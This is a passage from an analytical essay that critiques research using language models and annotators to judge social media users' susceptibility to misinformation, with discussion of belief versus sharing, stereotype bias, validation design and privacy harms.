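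The students also saw women as more gullible than men, but real differences between groups depend on the test. In the five-country COVID-19 survey, Roozenbeek and colleagues found women slightly less susceptible than men, and education made almost no difference. Neuroscience News' *Who Falls for Fake News?* describes a study of more than 66,000 people in which women and less educated people did worse at telling real headlines from fake ones. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, found no demographic profile that consistently indicated susceptibility. An annotator who relied on any of these stereotypes would be right in some settings and wrong in others.

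The answer can also depend on whether an annotator takes susceptibility to mean believing misinformation or sharing it. Borah and colleagues cite research in which younger adults in Britain and Brazil believed more COVID-19 misinformation, and other research in which older adults were more likely to share false articles. Someone who assumes that older people are more susceptible could therefore be right about sharing and wrong about belief.

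Politics is another likely source of shared error. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* describes research in which people judged those who shared their views to be more knowledgeable than those who didn't. Three annotators with the same politics might all pick the user from the other side. Liu and colleagues don't report their annotators' politics, so we can't tell how much this contributed to the kappa of 0.74.

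Chat models have stereotypes about misinformation too. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite news articles 30 times in a row while playing one of 21 roles. They checked each version with ten factual questions. The versions GPT-4o wrote as a young parent failed an average of 5.5 questions, the most of any role. Those it wrote as a medical expert or investigative journalist failed fewer than two.

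These results show what GPT-4o associates with each role, not how real parents treat the news. A judge with the same associations might wrongly rate Ann as more susceptible to misinformation because she tweeted about home schooling. If the annotators made the same error, it would raise the judge's agreement score.

### The indirect evidence for the trained model

Besides the annotators' judgements, Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that their trained model measures susceptibility. Its scores were clearly higher for users who had reposted a false tweet than for users who hadn't (p < 0.001). But this comparison used the training data, and the model had been trained to score reposters higher than non-reposters. Training it the same way on reposts of football news would separate football fans from other people. The model's 78.11% accuracy on pairs held back from training is better evidence,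 but it measures how well the model predicts sharing, not belief.

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with features of the users' language, which they measured with LIWC, a program that counts words by category. They found that the correlations matched earlier questionnaire research.

| Feature of the user's tweets | Correlation with the model's susceptibility score |
|---|---|
| Analytic thinking | −0.31 |
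| Swearing | 0.18 |
| Anger | 0.16 |
| Sadness | 0.14 |
| Political leaning | 0.13 |
| Religiosity | 0.10 |

The correlation with analytic thinking is the strongest. It means that picking the user with the less analytic language would match the trained model's choice on about 60% of pairs. But LIWC's analytic score rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, so it largely measures how formal the writing is, not how well the person reasons. LIWC and the trained model used the same people's tweets, and a model that simply treated informal writing as a sign of susceptibility would produce the same negative correlation.

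Even an accurate measure of reasoning would cover only part of susceptibility. Hubeny and colleagues found that people who reason more analytically are better at telling true claims from false ones, but are no more or less inclined to accept claims in general or to favour claims that suit their side.

The figure for political leaning is harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues don't state whether a high leaning score means left-wing or right-wing. LIWC's standard political category counts words about politics, such as "congress", without identifying the writer's side. If they used that category, the correlation of 0.13 shows only that people who write more about politics get slightly higher susceptibility scores. If a high leaning score means right-wing, the correlation gets little support from the survey by Roozenbeek and colleagues, which found no clear link between right-wing politics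 and susceptibility in its US sample.

The correlation with anger may partly reflect how much people post. For anger and anxiety, Liu and colleagues used each user's highest-scoring tweet instead of the average. If 1% of each user's tweets are angry, someone with 100 tweets has a 63% chance of at least one angry tweet, and someone with 300 has a 95% chance. Frequent posters would therefore look angrier, and they also have more opportunities to repost something false.

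A stronger check is to compare groups that should clearly differ. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) tested a gullibility questionnaire on scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society. The closest equivalent in the Twitter study is a comparison of occupations, since people who work in health should be more resistant than most to false claims about COVID-19. On the scale from −100 to 100, users in health and medicine averaged −5.48, almost the same as the −5.42 for finance and business. Users in education averaged −7.81.

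Liu and colleagues consider the low score for health workers consistent with earlier research, but a good measure should have separated them from bankers. ChatGPT assigned the occupations from users' own descriptions, so the health category may include wellness coaches as well as doctors, which could explain the result.

The regional differences are also small. Users in states that voted Republican in 2020 averaged −2.82, and users in states that voted Democratic averaged −3.66. The difference is in the direction Liu and colleagues expected, but it is less than one point on a 200-point scale.

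### Believing and reposting

Even a model that predicted every repost correctly might not correctly identify who believes what. A review by Pennycook and Rand, summarised by Bownds (2021) in *the psychology of fake news*, found a large disconnect between what people believe and what they share. It attributes this mainly to inattention, because people often share things without thinking about whether they are true. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which participants shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate.

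Many people also believe claims they would not share. In the climate survey Choi and colleagues used, 50% of participants believed that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity, but only 20% were willing to share the claim. So many of the non-reposters in the trained susceptibility model's data probably believed the claims and were mislabeled.

Belief and sharing can rank claims differently. *Information battleground* measured both on scales from 0 to 1 for negative false news about three places. Participants believed stories about Tanzania the most (0.44 on average) but were least willing to share them (0.28). Stories about the EU averaged 0.29 for belief and 0.30 for sharing. What people share depends partly on what matters to them, and a false story about a distant country may be easy to believe but not seem worth sharing.

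Liu and colleagues reply that nobody could collect people's reasons for reposting at scale. This is a good argument for training a model on reposts, since there would otherwise be far fewer examples. But it doesn't rule out checking the result on a smaller group, because researchers can ask a few hundred people about their beliefs, even if not 100,000. Inattentive sharing would also remain a problem even if ironic reposts are as rare as Liu and colleagues think.

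In the surveys used by Choi and colleagues, the rank correlation between believing false claims and being willing to share them was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. If the answers roughly followed a normal distribution, ordering pairs of participants by their exact willingness to share would match their order by belief only 62% to 71% of the time. Real reposts also depend on chance and on what people see, so they are probably an even weaker guide to belief.

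### Simulated people are too predictable

Choi and colleagues tested whether chat models' answers reflect this difference between belief and sharing. They used three surveys in which people had rated false claims, and had a range of models answer in the participants' place.

| Survey | Participants | False claims | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States, 2023 | 486 | 5 | Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals |
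| Climate change, United States, 2025 | 377 | 3 | Growing polar bear numbers show that global warming is exaggerated |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 2020 | 708 | 5 | Buying masks at a pharmacy will lead to election fraud |

For each participant, a model received a profile covering demographics such as age and education, attitudes, media habits, and the people they talked to. It then answered as that person, with separate prompts for belief and sharing. The models included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Choi and colleagues averaged the models' answers for each participant, then compared patterns in these averages with patterns in the participants' real answers.

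The averaged answers correlated only weakly with what individual participants believed. The rank correlations were 0.24 for health, 0.29 for climate and 0.32 for politics, equivalent to ordering about 58% to 61% of pairs correctly. For willingness to share the political claims, the correlation was 0.02, no better than guessing. These models were given far more relevant information about each person than five tweets would provide.

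The simulated answers also had a different structure. In the table, R² is the share of the differences between people that a statistical model could predict from their profiles.

| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief and sharing, real | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| R² for belief, real | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
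| R² for belief, simulated | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The chat models treated belief and sharing as almost the same thing. A judge that does this would take Ann's repost of the salt-water cure as near-proof that she believes it. The models also overstated how much susceptibility depends on a person's profile, since the real profiles explained only a small part of the differences in belief.

Averaging exaggerates this contrast because it removes some of the random variation between models but none of the variation in the real answers. Each average covered 13 combinations of model and prompting method. If everything the profiles left unexplained had been independent noise, a single combination would have had an R² of about 0.27 for health belief instead of 0.83. That is still about four times the real figure, so averaging can't explain the whole difference.

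The simulations also relied on the wrong parts of the profiles. With real participants, predictions got worse when Choi and colleagues removed either the attitudes and habits or the information about people's social networks, but with simulated answers, removing the network information made little or no difference. The models' written reasoning most often mentioned political leaning and trust in science, which are also prominent in published research on misinformation. Choi and colleagues found similar associations in the training texts of an open model, but they caution that this doesn't prove the training caused the bias.

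Tweets show little of someone's offline social network, so a judge of Twitter users could make little use of it anyway. The more relevant risk is that the judge would overweight familiar signs such as distrust of scientists. People who distrust scientists may be more likely on average to believe false claims, but the real surveys suggest that many individuals don't fit the pattern.

### Why 92% accuracy doesn't rank two people

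Borah and colleagues' results look much better, with alignment of up to 92%. That figure is the share of individual true-or-false answers that a fine-tuned model predicted correctly in a study with the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST). It doesn't measure a match with group averages, although they describe their system, BeliefSim, as simulating the susceptibility of demographic groups.

Most of that accuracy probably comes from information about the claim rather than the person. In their prompting experiments on an earlier MIST study, models given no information about the participant predicted 88.9% of answers correctly. Adding demographic details and typical beliefs for the person's group raised this only to 90.9%. On a smaller and harder set of rumours, adding the same information raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6%.

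One of the MIST claims is that the government is knowingly spreading disease through the airwaves and the food supply. If 90% of people reject it, a model that always predicts "false" is right 90% of the time. But the model makes the same prediction for Ann and Ben, so its predictions don't show which of them is more susceptible.

Group information has a similar limit. The typical beliefs in the best prompts came from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and were the same for everyone in a group. If Ann and Cara are both women and the prompt describes only women's typical beliefs, the model has no basis for telling them apart.

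Even when two people belong to different groups, accurate group averages are little help in judging which is more susceptible. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another believe a claim. If we pick a random person from each, the chance that only the first believes it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and the chance that only the second does is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. In the other 54% of cases, both believe it or neither does. Always picking the person from the first group would be right 55% of the time, counting ties as half right. The ten-point difference could help a health agency decide where to run a campaign, but it would be a poor reason to call one person more gullible than another.

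Borah and colleagues also tested whether models relied on demographic stereotypes. They selected claims that different groups had answered the same way, so the demographic label carried no information, and then swapped the label, for example from rural to urban. Some models, especially Llama and DeepSeek models, still often changed their predictions, most of all when the label described education or living area. The team's two-stage fine-tuning reduced these changes to almost zero. The same kind of swap could test a judge of Twitter users. If changing "my farm" to "my flat" in Ben's tweets makes the judge rate him as less susceptible, it is probably relying on a stereotype.

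### A test against people's own beliefs

A direct test of validity needs both people's posts and a measure of what those same people believe. Researchers could recruit social media users, collect their recent posts with consent, and have them judge an equal number of true and false claims. The claims should be current, because someone's posts from 2020 may not reflect what they believe now.

Asking people how gullible they are would be easier but less trustworthy. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), self-reported gullibility had no clear relationship with belief in made-up predictions, possibly because some participants didn't want to admit being gullible. A performance test avoids this problem and is practical on a large scale. According to *Global Study Reveals Who's Most Vulnerable to Misinformation*, 66,000 people from two dozen countries took the MIST for one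 study.

The researchers would then pair up the users and give the same five posts per user to annotators, a chat model and both embedding methods. They would score each method on its agreement with the annotators and with the belief test. A chat model that matched the annotators on 80% of pairs but the test on only 50%, no better than chance, would be reproducing human impressions without identifying who is susceptible. If it matched the test more often than the annotators did, its disagreements with them would count in its favor.

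Some pairs should match users on age group, education and politics. A judge that relies on stereotypes about these groups would do worse on such pairs than on mixed ones. The test should also ask about belief and willingness to share separately, to show which of them a judge detects. The users' actual reposts would provide a third comparison.

Researchers can also compare a judgement with later behaviour. In *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, George, Teunisse and Case (2020) gave 219 students a gullibility questionnaire and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. Students who clicked on a link had scored significantly higher than those who didn't. A similar study could show users new false claims some weeks after collecting their posts.

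The study would have to be fairly large, because even good measures may predict behaviour only weakly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that scores on a questionnaire about how easily people are persuaded were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results of individual experiments. Across three pooled experiments, the persuader's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for people who scored one standard deviation higher.

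If a judge is right on 58% of pairs, a study needs about 310 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge beats guessing. That means 620 people if each appears only once. The surveys used by Choi and colleagues cost roughly $10 per participant, so surveying that many people would cost about $6,000, before paying annotators. The score a judge can reach is also limited because no belief test is perfectly reliable. If the test's reliability is 0.8, even someone who knew everyone's true susceptibility would match the test's order on only about 85% of pairs.

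### Uses and harms

Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use susceptibility scores to study which communities are vulnerable as misinformation spreads, or to predict other behaviour. They also suggest that platforms or health agencies could use the scores to identify people at high risk of believing false claims and take preventive measures.

They also warn that the same scores could lead to privacy violations, stigma and targeted attacks. A list of people who are easy to mislead would be valuable to scammers and propagandists. Choi and colleagues add that researchers could reinforce prejudice about which groups are susceptible if they took a model's distorted picture at face value.

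To reduce the risks, Liu and colleagues plan to require anyone who uses their model to sign an agreement not to use it harmfully and to acknowledge that the scores may be wrong about individuals. This can restrain honest researchers, but it can't stop someone from training a similar model or asking a chat model instead. Liu and colleagues also write that they used no personally identifiable information, yet their appendix prints two users' account names next to their posts and susceptibility scores.

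They describe their model as a tool for finding trends, not for definitive assessments of individuals, which fits the evidence better than their proposal to identify users at high risk. Suppose a judge's scores correlated at 0.3 with true susceptibility, making them about as accurate as the friends' ratings of open-mindedness. If a platform flagged the highest-scoring 10% of users, only about 22% of those flagged would be among the most susceptible 10%.

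Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. Showing them an extra link to reliable health information would do little harm to those flagged by mistake, but restricting their accounts or labelling them gullible could do a lot. The flags would be useful to a scammer despite the false alarms, because choosing targets from the flagged group would more than double the chance of reaching someone in the most susceptible tenth.
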